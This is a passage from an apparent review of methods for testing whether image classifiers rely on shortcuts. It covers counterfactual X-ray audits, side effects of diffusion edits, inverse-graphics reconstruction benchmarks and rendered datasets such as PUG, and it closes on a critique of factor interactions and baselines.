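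The researchers drew ten training sets of about 5,000 to 6,000 images from a public collection. They varied the probability that an image with effusion was a PA image, from 0.50 in the first set to 0.95 in the last. At 0.95, 81.0% of the PA images showed effusion, compared with 0.6% of the AP images, so a classifier could do very well by recognising the view alone. At 0.50, the figures were 17.9% and 9.9%, so even the "unbiased" set contained a weak correlation between view and effusion.

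At each level, the researchers trained classifiers and tested them on patients excluded from training. For every test image, a generative model called RadCF produced a version of the same chest in the other view. RadCF converts the image to noise using the patient's recorded view, age, sex and effusion status, then converts the noise back to an image using the same details except for the view. The researchers counted how often the classifier's effusion prediction changed between the two images.

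The answer changed for 11% of the images when the planted shortcut was weakest and for 47% when it was strongest. The rate of changed answers rose almost steadily with the shortcut's strength, with a rank correlation of 0.94. As a control, the researchers mirrored, shifted or recoloured the original images without changing the view. The rate then stayed flat across the ten levels of shortcut strength, so the more biased classifiers were not simply more sensitive to any disturbance.

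They also tried to remove the reliance by adding images with the view switched to the training data. At the strongest level, this cut the rate of changed answers from 59% to 12%. A differently trained version of RadCF made these extra images, so that a classifier could not pass the audit just by getting used to the auditor's quirks. (The 59% is for the same kind of untreated classifier that gave 47% in the main audit, so the rate is only a rough gauge.)

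Xing and colleagues argue that ordinary scores would not have revealed the shortcut. They measured AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random image with effusion above a random one without, and it stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 on the real images. This range is a little puzzling, because a classifier that used only the view would score about 0.96 on images with the strongest planted correlation. The test images may have had a weaker correlation than the training images, or the classifiers may have used the view less than they could have. In the first case, the AUC did indicate a problem, since it fell as the bias grew, but it did not indicate the cause.

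The audit therefore works for a cue that the researchers already suspected and that affects the whole image. Smaller cues need their own checks. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) planted one such cue, a copyright tag, in the corner of face photographs and made its visibility correlate with smiling. Their main aim in the paper, *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, was to correct classifiers.

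### What else an edit changes

People who prefer renderers can reply that none of these methods holds everything else fixed. Two staged photographs of chairs in different rooms also differ in the chair, the lamp, the phone and the clutter. Randomising evens out these differences over thousands of pictures, but it can't show which of them caused a mistake on any one picture.

An edit can fail to make the requested change, or it can change something else as well. *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes an audit that lists both faults, as "unimplemented" and "unintended" changes. In Prabhu and colleagues' study, people gave the edits 3.7 out of 5 for carrying out the request and 4.5 for changing nothing irrelevant. Background edits scored lowest for carrying out the request, at 3.3, sometimes because the program had altered the wrong part of the picture.

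Unintended changes are also systematic. When Prabhu and colleagues changed "woman" to "lifeguard", the diffusion model also changed the person's apparent gender and added muscles. When they changed "people" to "athletes", it changed someone's apparent race. Like a classifier, a diffusion model learns from photographs in which certain attributes occur together, so the attribute it changes unintentionally may be the cue that the test was supposed to hold fixed. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this problem, with 316 pairs of descriptions that differ in one attribute and 192 further edits towards or away from stereotypes.

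The chest X-ray study has some of the clearest measurements. Xing and colleagues used separate classifiers to judge RadCF's edits. In the table, bold figures show how often an edit made the requested change, and the others show how often an attribute that should have stayed the same did.

| Edit | View | Effusion | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the view | **99.6%** | 72.6% | 94.8% |
| Change the effusion | 99.7% | **65.9%** | 96.8% |
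| Change the sex | 99.7% | 80.7% | **96.4%** |
| Change the age | 98.6% | 82.7% | 90.8% |

The worst leak is from view to effusion, the pair the audit depends on. The judge's reading for effusion changed after more than a quarter of the view edits. Some of these changes are due to errors by the judges, which were far from perfect at detecting effusion, and to the use of a different judge for each view. The choice of judge makes a big difference, as the success rate for the same effusion edits ranged from 32% to 47% across six other classifiers.

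Leakage can hardly explain why the rate of changed answers rose from 11% to 47%, because the same generator edited the images at every level. But leakage makes a single rate hard to interpret. If an audit of an unfamiliar classifier gave a rate of 20%, nobody could tell how much came from a shortcut and how much from fluid that the edit had added or removed.

General-purpose editors can make many more unintended changes. Xing and colleagues asked SDXL, a widely used text-to-image model, to change the effusion in 1,000 X-rays. It succeeded in 78%, but according to the judges' readings it also changed the patient's sex in 32% and the view in 25%. A specialised editor that confined the change to a marked region altered the sex in only 3% and the view in under 1%, but it made the requested change in only 57%.

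Filtering out bad edits helps, but Prabhu et al., Vendrow et al. and Yin et al. all filtered with CLIP. CLIP is poor at matching colours to objects, so an edit that gave the new colour to the wrong object could easily pass the filter. Statistical methods can also detect a generator that mixes factors.

Some factors are still easier to control with a renderer. The segmentation program can move an object sideways or shrink it, but it cannot turn a drill around to show its other side. Yin and colleagues found that their night scenes looked less realistic than those from an older method, and they suspect that diffusion models handle brightness and light poorly.

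In *BLURD*, Repasky, Dick and Abbasnejad (2024) tried to combine the two approaches. They rendered people in Blender and used a diffusion model to make the renders look like photographs, guided by the depth, surface directions and colours from Blender. When they gave the diffusion model only a written description, the colours of the hair, shirt and background often ran into one another. CLIP models recognised the attributes more accurately in the fully guided images than in the plain renders, which may mean that CLIP works better on realistic pictures. But the diffusion model uses part of CLIP to process its captions, which may have given CLIP an advantage.

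## The case for testing whether a model can rebuild the scene

Some researchers think that picking the right label or caption is too easy a test. They argue that a model that understands a picture should be able to recover the scene behind it, including where the objects stand, what they are made of and where the light comes from. *IR3D-Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from the physicist Richard Feynman's line, "What I cannot create, I do not understand," and tests whether models can recover scenes in this way.

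A model can correctly answer "left" or "right" by guessing, but it is unlikely to guess the coordinates of an elephant and a camel. Mistakes in a rebuilt scene are more informative, because a tester can see whether the model misplaced the elephant or left out the camel. The tester can also look at the rebuilt scene from behind, or move the elephant and render the picture again.

### From blocks to differentiable rendering

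Researchers call this task inverse graphics because it amounts to running a renderer backwards, from an image to the objects, materials, lights and camera that would produce it. The idea goes back to Lawrence Roberts's 1963 MIT thesis. Roberts wrote a program that turned a photograph of simple blocks into a line drawing, then turned the drawing into a three-dimensional description that the program could display from other viewpoints. Later researchers worked on parts of the problem. In 1970 Berthold Horn worked out how to recover the shape of a smooth object from its shading, and in 1978 Harry Barrow and Jay Tenenbaum proposed separating an image into properties such as surface colour and illumination.

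A general strategy for rebuilding a scene from an image is analysis by synthesis, which some psychologists think also describes human vision well. A program guesses the scene, renders it, compares the result with the image and revises the guess. Picture, a programming language from 2015, let researchers write such programs for many kinds of scene. Yin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-as-Inverse-Graphics Agent via Interleaved Multimodal Reasoning*, credit it with early successes on faces, bodies and objects.

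Revising a guess about the scene is slow without a way to tell which direction to change it. Differentiable rendering, the subject of Kato and colleagues' survey, helps by calculating, along with the image, how much each pixel would change if any one scene setting changed slightly.

Many methods since 2020 store the scene in a neural network or as a cloud of soft coloured blobs. These methods can be very good at showing a scene from new viewpoints, but He, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Thinking in Blender* that such representations usually mix shape, material and light, so a user can't simply dim a lamp. Their system belongs to a newer line of work in which a vision-language model writes the scene as a Blender program.

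### One step of the search

If x is the image and R the renderer, inverse graphics looks for the scene

ŝ = argmin over s of [ D(R(s), x) + λ C(s) ]

D measures the difference between the render and the image, for example as the sum of squared differences between their pixels. C is the prior, a penalty for unlikely scenes, such as one with a mug the size of a car. The number λ sets how much the prior counts.

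A scene with one matte patch and one lamp is enough to show how the search works. Let a be the share of light that the patch reflects and L the amount of light that reaches it, so that the pixel's value is a × L. In the photograph this value is 0.40. The program starts by guessing a pale patch in weak light, with a = 0.8 and L = 0.4. Leaving out the prior, one iteration goes like this:

1. Render the guess, which gives 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.
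2. Compare it with the photograph. The pixel is too dark by 0.08, so D = 0.08² = 0.0064.
3. Calculate how D responds to each setting. The derivative is 2 × (−0.08) × 0.4 = −0.064 for a, and 2 × (−0.08) × 0.8 = −0.128 for L. Raising either would reduce the error, and raising L would reduce it faster.
4. Move each setting against its derivative, here by a quarter of the derivative's size. The new guess is a = 0.816 and L = 0.432, which renders as 0.353.

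After a few more iterations the program settles at about a = 0.84 and L = 0.48, and the pixel matches. A real scene may have thousands of settings and a million pixels, but the steps are the same.

The method needs a decent first guess. Suppose that guess has a mug's handle on the left and the photograph has it on the right. Turning the mug by one degree brings the two handles no closer to overlapping, so following the derivatives won't lead the program to turn it halfway round. The program may instead shrink the handle, which reduces the error, and get stuck there.

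### Many scenes for one image

If the program starts from a dark patch in strong light, with a = 0.2 and L = 1.6, the first render is again 0.32, but the search ends at about a = 0.25 and L = 1.6. So a pale surface that reflects 84% of the light produces the same pixel value, 0.40, as a dark one that reflects 25% under a lamp more than three times as bright. Both solutions fit perfectly, so a sharper photograph would not help to choose between them.

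The program's choice of surface depends on the prior. If C penalises lamps far from a typical brightness of 0.5, the program will choose the pale surface. That is reasonable in most rooms but would be wrong under a spotlight, even though the render would match the photograph just as well. The rest of the image can narrow the possibilities. For example, a second surface under the same lamp fixes the ratio between the two reflectances, but not either value.

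Distance causes similar trouble, since a 10-centimetre mug at one metre has the same outline as a mug twice the size at two metres. *TelePhysica* (Shu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for turning photographs into scenes for physical simulation, gives the example of an object floating a few centimetres above a table. If its size is adjusted to fit, it has the same outline as an object resting on the table.

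Some of the scene is also hidden. In one of He and colleagues' test images, most of a basket's contents are out of sight. The basket held bread sticks in the original scene, but their system filled it with round loaves.

The picture is consistent with loaves, so it would be harsh to call them a failure of understanding. A system that produced bread sticks might just have made a luckier guess or seen the scene in training. It is therefore best to judge a reconstruction on what the image determines, such as the number of visible objects and which one covers which. Where the image is ambiguous, the reconstruction mainly shows what the model assumes. Those assumptions can be worth knowing too, since a model that always assumes ordinary lighting may do badly under a spotlight.

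### Models that write scene code

*IR3D-Bench* tested whether more than 20 vision-language models could rebuild images from CLEVR, a set of rendered scenes that each contain three to ten simple shapes. Each model received an image and the camera settings, and returned a list of every object's position, shape, colour, size and material. Blender then rendered an image from the list.

Most of the models counted the objects almost perfectly but were poor at placing them. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score for relations such as "left of" and "behind", with 55% correct, and GPT-4o scored 30%. The outlines of the rebuilt objects hardly overlapped the originals. The measure here is the area that two outlines share divided by the area they cover together, and the best model averaged 0.11 out of 1. (The paper's text gives other figures for some of these measures. These come from its table of results.)

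The scores for colour, shape, size and material were all above 90 out of 100, but the scoring was lenient. The scoring program paired up the objects so that their attributes matched as closely as possible, then used CLIP to compare the words. CLIP tends to rate even "red" and "blue" as fairly similar. The lowest colour score of any model that completed the test was 91.

Liu, Li and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness was imprecise vision rather than tool use. But when they showed GPT-4o its own render next to the target and let it revise its answer ten times, its scenes became about as good as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. GPT-4o could therefore do better than its first attempt suggested.

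VIGA, a system by Yin, Ge and colleagues, is built around this kind of revision. The model plans a change, writes Blender code and runs it. It then inspects the result, moving the camera if necessary, and writes notes for the next round. In one example, a basketball cuts into a table. The model has already tried heights of 0.7 and 0.8, and because both attempts are still in its memory, it can settle on 0.75. This is analysis by synthesis again, except that the model's judgement replaces both the formula for D and the derivatives. The model can make large changes that derivatives would never lead to, such as moving the handle to the other side, but it can't correct an error it doesn't detect.

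The researchers tested VIGA on 27 tasks in which a model must change a Blender scene to match a target picture. On tasks that required positioning the camera correctly, GPT-4o, which also judged the results, scored 0.58 out of 5 when it wrote the code in one go, 1.44 with VIGA, and 3.25 when VIGA tried four versions of each change and kept the best. On tasks that combined exploring a scene with editing it, the score rose only from 0.25 to 1.61. When building whole scenes from scratch, GPT-4o often failed to move the camera to where it could see the overall layout.

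The system built by He and colleagues works in stages, much as a 3D artist would. The model first lists the objects and their parts and builds a rough version from simple shapes. It then refines the geometry, materials, arrangement and lighting, in that order. At each stage, a second copy of the model checks only what that stage is meant to change. The materials stage, for example, can't alter any shapes. These limits keep one error from hiding another, but an early mistake can carry through to the end.

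The researchers compared their staged system with VIGA, using Claude Opus 4.7 in both. They used an image-recognition network to measure the similarity between render and target. On one set of rendered test scenes, the staged system scored 0.72 and VIGA scored 0.62. When VIGA could also use specialised programs to cut out objects and turn them into 3D models, its score fell to 0.55, partly because Claude kept painting over the supplied objects' textures.

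The underlying model was the same each time, so the scores depend on the procedure around the model as well as the model itself. Comparing two models therefore requires running both with the same procedure, though that procedure may still suit one of them better. None of the systems closely matched the pixels of the original. The staged system's average pixel score corresponds to a typical error of about a fifth of the full brightness range.

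Models have improved since, but rebuilding a scene from a single photograph remains difficult. *LEGO-Anything* (2026) combines checks of the scene file with scores for shape and appearance. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 53.4% on indoor scenes and 39.6% on outdoor ones. Agents often started from a poor first version, made edits that worsened it, or misjudged their own results. In *3DHarnessBench*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026) had seven agents rebuild single objects. All seven did better when they could examine the target freely in 3D than when they had only several views of it, so some of the difficulty comes from how little a few pictures show.

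### Rebuilding a video

A video is harder to rebuild than a photograph, but it contains more evidence about the scene. For example, a heavy ball and a light one may look alike until they hit something. *4DCodeBench* (Shen, Kovačič and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 short videos of things such as colliding objects, folding cloth, pouring liquid and tearing bread. Half the videos were real footage and half came from physics simulators. Each model had to write a program to build the scene, animate it and render a matching video, without using the original video when the program ran.

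The overall score averages the scores for appearance, motion in the image, depth, 3D shape and 3D motion. For the simulated videos, the researchers could compare the reconstructed shapes and paths with the true ones. They also collected 3,587 judgements from 76 people on which of two reconstructions was closer to the original. The model ranking from these judgements was very close to the automatic one.

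| Model | Overall | Appearance | 3D shape | 3D motion | Programs that simulate the physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (maximum reasoning) | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 76% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 40% |

Every model scored higher on appearance and 3D shape than on motion. GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.91 on appearance and 3D shape, and 0.67 on the two motion scores.

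The last column matters most for judging understanding from a reconstruction. Across all 18 models, 67% of the programs calculated the motion directly as a function of time. Sometimes this is correct physics, as with the formula for a falling ball. More often the program drew a smooth curve through positions that the model had chosen. For the tearing bread, Claude Fable 5.1 simulated a material that breaks under strain, while GPT-6 Astra wrote a formula that moves a crack down the loaf.

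A program can produce a good match by simulating physics or by moving objects along prescribed paths, and the model with the highest overall score simulated physics less often than the runner-up. But a program that moves a ball along a fixed curve has no mass or friction to change, so it can't predict what a heavier ball would do. Shen, Kovačič and colleagues acknowledge that prescribed paths can score highly, and suggest changing the starting conditions or forces and checking whether the program still predicts the outcome. That would be a much better test of whether the model had worked out the physics.

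### Using a rebuilt scene in an audit

A reconstruction could let a tester alter a photographed scene the way they would alter a virtual one in a renderer. Suppose a classifier mislabels a photograph of a mug on a desk, and the tester suspects the light. An agent rebuilds the desk as a scene ŝ. The tester renders ŝ, moves the lamp, renders it again, and runs the classifier on both images. He et al. relit their reconstructions of some pendant lamps and a sailboat. They also shook a rebuilt table so that the mugs on it slid around, which would be hard to do by editing the photograph.

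The two renders differ only in the tester's change, but the photograph and the unaltered render differ in many small ways. The tester should first check that the classifier makes the same mistake on the unaltered render as on the photograph. If it doesn't, comparing the renders can't explain the original mistake. Even if it does, the mistake may have a different cause in the render. The tester should also avoid changes that depend on the agent's guesses about the scene. Moving a lamp slightly is fairly safe, but turning the mug around reveals a side that the agent made up.

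One way to keep the look of a photograph is to let the rebuilt scene guide a generative model, as the BLURD researchers did with people rendered in Blender. Shu and colleagues do this for video. They simulate a towel being pulled, for example, and a video model turns the simulation into realistic footage. When they gave a large video model only the photograph and a written instruction, it folded the lower-right corner of the towel whether they had asked for the lower-left or the upper-right. When the simulation guided the model, the towel moved in the correct direction.

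*Counterfactual World Models via Digital Twin-conditioned Video Diffusion* (Shen, Maksutova and colleagues, 2025) uses a much simpler kind of reconstruction. Its "digital twin" is structured text that lists each object in a video frame with its category, appearance, position, depth and outline. To show what would happen if, for example, there were no food on the table, a language model edits the text and predicts how the entries will change over the following frames. An image editor alters the first frame to match, and a video model generates the rest. In this example, a squirrel that had been eating starts to search.

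A language model judged how well the results matched the request on a benchmark of video edits that require some reasoning. The system scored between 59% and 64%, depending on difficulty, while the best of five other methods scored between 37% and 44%. On a second benchmark, the system's score fell from 63% to 44% when the researchers removed the digital twin, an explicit list of objects, so the list seems to help.

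These videos are less suitable for an audit, though, because a language model decides what follows from the change, with no physics engine to constrain it. When asked to replace a car with a motorcycle, the system produced three outcomes. In one, the motorcycle drove just as the car had, and in another it sped out of the frame and came back. All three are plausible, but a tester who compared the second of these with the original video would be changing both the vehicle and its path.

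The other use of a reconstruction needs no new images. A model's answer to a question reveals little about how it reads the scene, but scene code commits it to particular sizes and positions, and a tester who knows the true ones can check them. In Dan's test, for example, three strong models wrongly answered that a pink cube would not fit through a gap. They may have thought the cube too large, the gap too narrow or the cube too far away. If they had to rebuild the scene first, their code would contain a width for the cube, a width for the gap and a distance for each, and the tester could see which was wrong. (The same kind of explicit scene record can also help to diagnose video models.)

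This test only works if the model uses the same reading of the scene when it answers questions as when it writes code, and it may not. Zou and Marttinen found the correct depth order inside a model that was giving wrong answers about depth. Researchers can check for this by asking the question and requesting the reconstruction separately, then comparing the answer with the reconstructed scene. If the cube fits in that scene but the model answers that it doesn't, the model has recovered the layout but failed to use it in its answer.

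### Seeing without rebuilding

One objection is that seeing and rebuilding are different skills. Most people can recognise a bicycle, but few could draw one with the frame in the right place, and even fewer could write Blender code to build one.

Shu and colleagues' results show how much coding errors can affect this kind of test. They had an agent rebuild 100 photographs of tabletop objects, and 98 of its first attempts failed the visual check. In 68 of these, the 3D meshes were faulty or attached to the wrong objects, and in 26 the script or the renderer crashed. Only four failed because the outlines didn't match the photograph. After the agent received error reports and revised its work, 85 of the scenes passed, so the initial failure rate alone could badly understate how well it sees.

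Conversely, a scene can match the picture and still be wrong. To catch such scenes, the researchers switched on gravity for one second and rejected the scene if anything fell, tipped over or started inside something else. Of 95 scenes that had come to look right, 84 failed this check the first time. In a separate test, a stack of kitchen sponges lined up well with the photograph but had a hidden gap under the top sponge, and part of that sponge dropped almost seven centimetres.

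However, the figure of 84 overstates how often the agent misread the picture. In 36 cases, the fault was another coding error, an invalid entry for an object's rotation or its resistance to turning. In 45, objects overlapped or the agent had confused fixed objects with movable ones. Only three scenes failed because something drifted or fell. With feedback, 81 of the 100 scenes eventually passed both checks, but even these may have errors that don't show up under gravity. For instance, the system fills in typical values of mass, stiffness and friction for the material rather than measuring them from the photograph.

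A good reconstruction is better evidence than a bad one. A model that places ten objects correctly must have taken their positions from the image somehow, while a model that fails may have misjudged the positions or mistyped a line of code. Testers can reduce this uncertainty by asking for a simple list instead of a program, as Liu, Li and colleagues did, or by giving the model error reports and several attempts.

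Other researchers question whether a model needs to recover the scene at all. MuZero, a Google DeepMind system from 2020, learned to play Go, chess and Atari games by predicting what would follow from its moves. It predicted only what it needed to choose a move, such as how good a position was, and didn't have to reproduce the board or the screen. A representation of this kind can leave out the texture of a wall or the exact place of a lamp. For many tasks that is an advantage, because the model uses no resources on details that don't affect the decision. A test that requires the whole scene would give the model a lower score for leaving them out.

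The details that a model leaves out can matter when someone later uses it for a different task. That is a reason to test for those particular details, which researchers can do without a full reconstruction. Koishigarina and colleagues used a simple classifier to read which animal had which texture from CLIP's image embeddings. CLIP cannot write scene code, and neither can the ImageNet classifiers in most of the experiments on shortcuts.

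Reconstruction is also limited as a way to find shortcuts, because it shows what a model can recover from an image but not what its answer depends on. A model could rebuild a desk perfectly, including the mug, the coffee and the lamp, and still identify the mug only because of the coffee. Testing for that shortcut would require removing the coffee from the scene and asking the model again.

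## Can a failure be traced to one factor?

If a classifier recognises a mug by the coffee in it, removing the coffee should change its answer. Renderers make this test easy to run. But even if a renderer changes only one setting and that change makes the model fail, this does not prove that the model relies on a shortcut.

### What a changed answer shows

The tester can compare the two scene files to confirm that only one setting changed, but one setting can control more than one visual cue. In PUG: Animals, the background is a single setting with 64 values, including "TokyoDay", "TokyoNight" and "OceanFloor". Moving an elephant from Tokyo by day to Tokyo by night changes the light on the elephant as well as the street behind it. When *PUG* attributes a failure to the background, "background" therefore has to mean the whole environment, including its lighting.

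It is easier to show that the change caused the failure, since a matched pair of images settles that for the scene in question.

Tracing a failure to a shortcut is harder than tracing it to a setting, because a shortcut is a cue and one setting can change several cues at once. When a tester moves a lamp from the front of a mug to the side, the shading, highlight and shadow all change. If the model no longer recognises the mug, any of these changes could be the reason. More renders can separate some of them. The tester could brighten the second image until its average brightness matches the first or, unlike a photographer, switch off the shadow without moving the lamp.

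The model may also have failed because the picture no longer contains enough information. In an extreme case, the room is completely dark and nobody could recognise the mug. In a less extreme case, the tester turns the mug until its handle is out of sight, and the model answers "bowl". The handle is a good cue for telling mugs from bowls, so a model without any shortcuts might also answer "bowl".

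Evidence for a shortcut has to show that the model's errors change with the cue. If a model relies on grass to recognise cows, it should miss cows on sand even when they are just as visible as cows on grass, and it should sometimes label other animals on grass as cows. The mug experiment with 3DB was fairly persuasive because the model's answers moved towards "coffee mug" as the liquid became more like coffee.

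### Coloured light in PUG: ImageNet

PUG: ImageNet shows how hard it can be to interpret a low score. The *PUG* team took 724 3D models from 151 ImageNet classes and changed one setting at a time, including the object's pose, size and texture, the background and the light. Changing the light appeared to be devastating. Twelve of the 13 classifiers scored between 3.3% and 19.1% on these images. (The other one scored below 1% on every factor.)

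The table gives the percentage accuracy of five of the models. Swin is a transformer, a network that compares patches of the image with one another. DINOv2 is a Meta model trained on unlabelled photographs.

| Model | ImageNet photographs | Size changed | Background changed | Light changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 83.6 | 52.9 | 42.0 | 19.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 35.7 | 29.5 | 13.6 |
| DINOv2 | 84.5 | 43.1 | 30.9 | 6.1 |
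| CLIP, larger version | 72.8 | 50.6 | 33.0 | 4.3 |
| CLIP, smaller version | 66.6 | 42.2 | 26.0 | 3.3 |

The paper calls this factor "light intensity", but its seven values differ in colour: one is white, and the others are fully saturated red, green, blue, cyan, magenta and yellow. Coloured lamps remove information, so failures under them don't necessarily show that the models depend on ordinary lighting. For example, a leaf that reflects 10% of red light, 60% of green and 10% of blue looks green under a white lamp, because its red, green and blue values are in the ratio 0.1 : 0.6 : 0.1. If the only lamp is pure red, those values are 0.1, 0 and 0, and the leaf looks almost black. Every other surface also becomes some shade of red, so the image has one useful colour channel instead of three.

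The light images also differ from the others in their surroundings. The team changed pose, size and texture on a salt flat, their plainest background, but changed the light in an opera house. The last column and the "size" column therefore differ in location as well as in the factor changed.

The published scores alone show that the place matters. Each object appears once under each of the seven lights, so the score is the average of seven accuracies. Even if a model failed on every coloured image, its accuracy under white light could be at most seven times its score. For the larger CLIP model this limit is 7 × 4.3 = 30.1%, but the same model averaged 50.6% across sizes on the salt flat. At least 20 points of the difference must therefore come from the opera house or the way the white lamp lights it, rather than from coloured light. For the smaller CLIP model, the limit is 23.1%, compared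 with 42.2% on the salt flat. The dataset records the light in every image, so anyone could score the white images separately and use them as the baseline.

Human scores would also help show whether a model fails under a blue lamp because it misses something people can easily see or because the image is too hard for people as well. *PUG* compares models with one another and gives no human scores. These scores matter more for PUG: ImageNet than for PUG: Animals because, as *PUG* notes, the 3D models in PUG: ImageNet vary significantly in quality, and images in which something blocks the view were not removed.

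The team checked whether a classifier could recognise the objects at all. ResNet-101 got at least one image right in all but three of the 151 classes, and the team assumed that its failures in those 148 classes were probably due to the changed factors. But one correct answer is weak evidence that a model can recognise a class. ResNet-101 passed this test for "locomotive" with an accuracy of 0.31%, or about one image in 320. Since it almost never recognised a locomotive, the background does not explain its failures in that class.

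### A second test of coloured light

In a master's thesis at the University of Bamberg, *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset*, Leinberger (2026) also tested coloured light in Unreal Engine and got a very different result. Leinberger took three 3D models from each of 55 categories and varied the camera position, material, background, light and fog one at a time. The large version of DINOv2 was right on 43.8% of the images in natural light and 45.0% to 47.5% in red, green, blue or yellow light. But ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 18.8% in natural light to 10.0% in red light.

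So coloured light doesn't have to ruin recognition, and the very low scores on PUG: ImageNet are probably due in large part to how the team built and lit that scene. The two tests are not a close match, though, because the *PUG* team used a smaller DINOv2 and the lamps and rooms were different. Leinberger also classified each render by finding the ImageNet photographs with the most similar DINOv2 representations.

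Leinberger ranks the factors by the difference between the best and worst setting:

| Factor | Number of settings | DINOv2, large | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 5 | 25.6 points | 16.7 points |
| Material | 6 | 21.3 points | 15.6 points |
| Background | 6 | 7.5 points | 14.4 points |
| Light | 6 | 4.4 points | 11.3 points |
| Fog | 2 | 1.9 points | 0.6 points |

This ranking depends heavily on the settings chosen. The worst camera position was directly above the object, and one of the worst materials was glass, which can make an object hard to see. With less extreme settings, either camera position or material might have ranked lower. A factor with six settings also has more chances to produce an extreme score than one with two. Each setting had only 160 images, so one image changes the score by about 0.6 points. The gap between DINOv2's best and worst scores for light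 is seven images, and fog changes ResNet-50's score by one image.

DINOv2 scored 81.1% on ImageNet's photographs but only 38.6% on the rendered set as a whole. Leinberger attributes such drops to "spurious shortcuts" involving texture, background and familiar lighting. But DINOv2 scored only 43.8% in the control condition, where the objects had their own textures and faced the camera in natural light on a plain background. It had therefore lost about 37 of the 42.5 points before Leinberger changed any factor. The 3D models, the choice of classes or the look of the renders might have caused that loss, but varying light and background gives no grounds for attributing it to either.

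### When two factors act together

Even a well-chosen baseline leaves a problem, because the effect of one factor can depend on another. Here is an invented example. A classifier looks at a rendered truck by day and by night, upright and tilted, with these accuracies:

| | Upright | Tilted |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 85% |
| Night | 85% | 40% |

A tester who changes one factor at a time starts with the upright truck by day, where accuracy is 90%. Tilting the truck lowers accuracy by 5 points, and so does changing the scene to night, so the classifier looks robust. If the two effects added up, accuracy on a tilted truck at night would be 80%. It is actually 40%, but the tester misses this because they never make both changes at once.

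A second tester renders all four combinations and averages the scores. Upright trucks average (90 + 85) / 2 = 87.5% and tilted ones (85 + 40) / 2 = 62.5%, so tilting lowers the score by 25 points on average. Night also lowers it by 25 points on average. The tester can tell from these averages that something is wrong, but neither matches the drop in any actual scene, because tilting the truck lowers the score by 5 points by day and 45 at night.

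The interaction is the difference between those two effects:

(85 − 40) − (90 − 85) = 45 − 5 = 40 points

Accuracy falls by 50 points between the upright truck by day and the tilted truck at night. The tilt alone accounts for 5 of those points, the darkness alone for another 5, and the remaining 40 are lost only when the two occur together. One could split the 40 points equally, giving each factor 25 in total, but that split is only a convention. Most of the drop required both the tilt and the darkness, so it can't be traced to either one alone.

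The result also depends on the starting point. A tester who began with the tilted truck at night would find that either setting it upright or switching to daylight gains 45 points, and might report two severe weaknesses where the first tester reported none.

### Every combination, or one factor at a time

PUG: Animals avoids this problem because it contains every combination of its factors. Its 215,040 images cover three sizes, four textures and four camera angles for each animal and background. A researcher can measure the effect of size separately for each background, or for each texture and camera angle.

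Having every combination also lets researchers choose which ones a model sees in training. The *PUG* team trained a ResNet-50 on images from 50 of the backgrounds, and it was right on about 80% of the images from the other 14. Its accuracy fell rather than rose when the training images showed some of the animals in all 64 backgrounds. A possible reason is that these were now the only animals the model had seen in the 14 backgrounds, so it learned to use those backgrounds as a cue for those animals, which would be an unintended shortcut.

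PUG: ImageNet has too many factors to render every combination, so it changes one factor at a time. This takes 122 images per object, or 88,328 in all. Rendering every combination of the same settings would take about 1.1 billion images per object, or about 36 years on a single graphics processor at one second per image. Changing one factor at a time can show how a teapot's size affects recognition on a salt flat, but not whether size matters more in a dark subway.

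Interactions can also occur inside a model without changing its answers. The *PUG* team measured how the embedding of an image moved when they changed one factor. If vᵢ is the change in the embedding for one animal and vⱼ the change for another, they calculated

cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) = vᵢ · vⱼ / (|vᵢ| |vⱼ|)

The score is 1 if a change moves two animals' embeddings in the same direction and 0 if the directions are unrelated. Averaged over nine vision-language models, it was 0.78 for a change of background, 0.15 for texture and 0.06 for size. A new background shifted the embeddings of a penguin and a cat in much the same way, while the effect of a new size depended almost entirely on the animal.

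The formula divides by the lengths of the changes, so the score doesn't measure how far an embedding moved. Leinberger uses the same formula but treats a high score as a sign of sensitivity. After further training on ImageNet, DINOv2's score for backgrounds rose from 0.41 to 0.91, and Leinberger concludes that the training destroyed the model's invariance. But the higher score means that agreement between objects rose, which could happen even if every embedding moved less than before. The accuracies are better evidence for the conclusion, since the gap between the best and worst background grew from 7.5 to 14.4 points.

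Even a set with every combination can give misleading results if the analysis compares the wrong parts of it. Leinberger made a second set showing each object in nine colours of plain plastic from each of the five camera positions. DINOv2 scored 48.1% on objects with their original textures and about 31% on the plastic versions, and Leinberger concludes that removing the texture caused the 17-point drop.

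The first set suggests otherwise. It also shows the objects in their original textures from all five positions, and averaging those scores gives the third column here (all figures are in per cent):

| Model | Original texture, as Leinberger compares it | Original texture, average of five views | Plastic, average of nine colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large | 48.1 | 32.6 | 30.7 |
| DINOv3, large | 47.5 | 37.1 | 36.5 |
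| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 9.9 | 10.3 |

The effect of plastic almost disappears when the views are matched. The scores in the second column are about what the front view alone would give, which is the easiest view for most models, while the plastic scores include the view from above. If so, the 17-point difference comes more from camera position than from texture. Other materials do seem to matter. In the first set, with the camera fixed in front, changing the objects to glass lowered DINOv2's accuracy from 43.8% to 22.5%.

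### Counting the answers that survive

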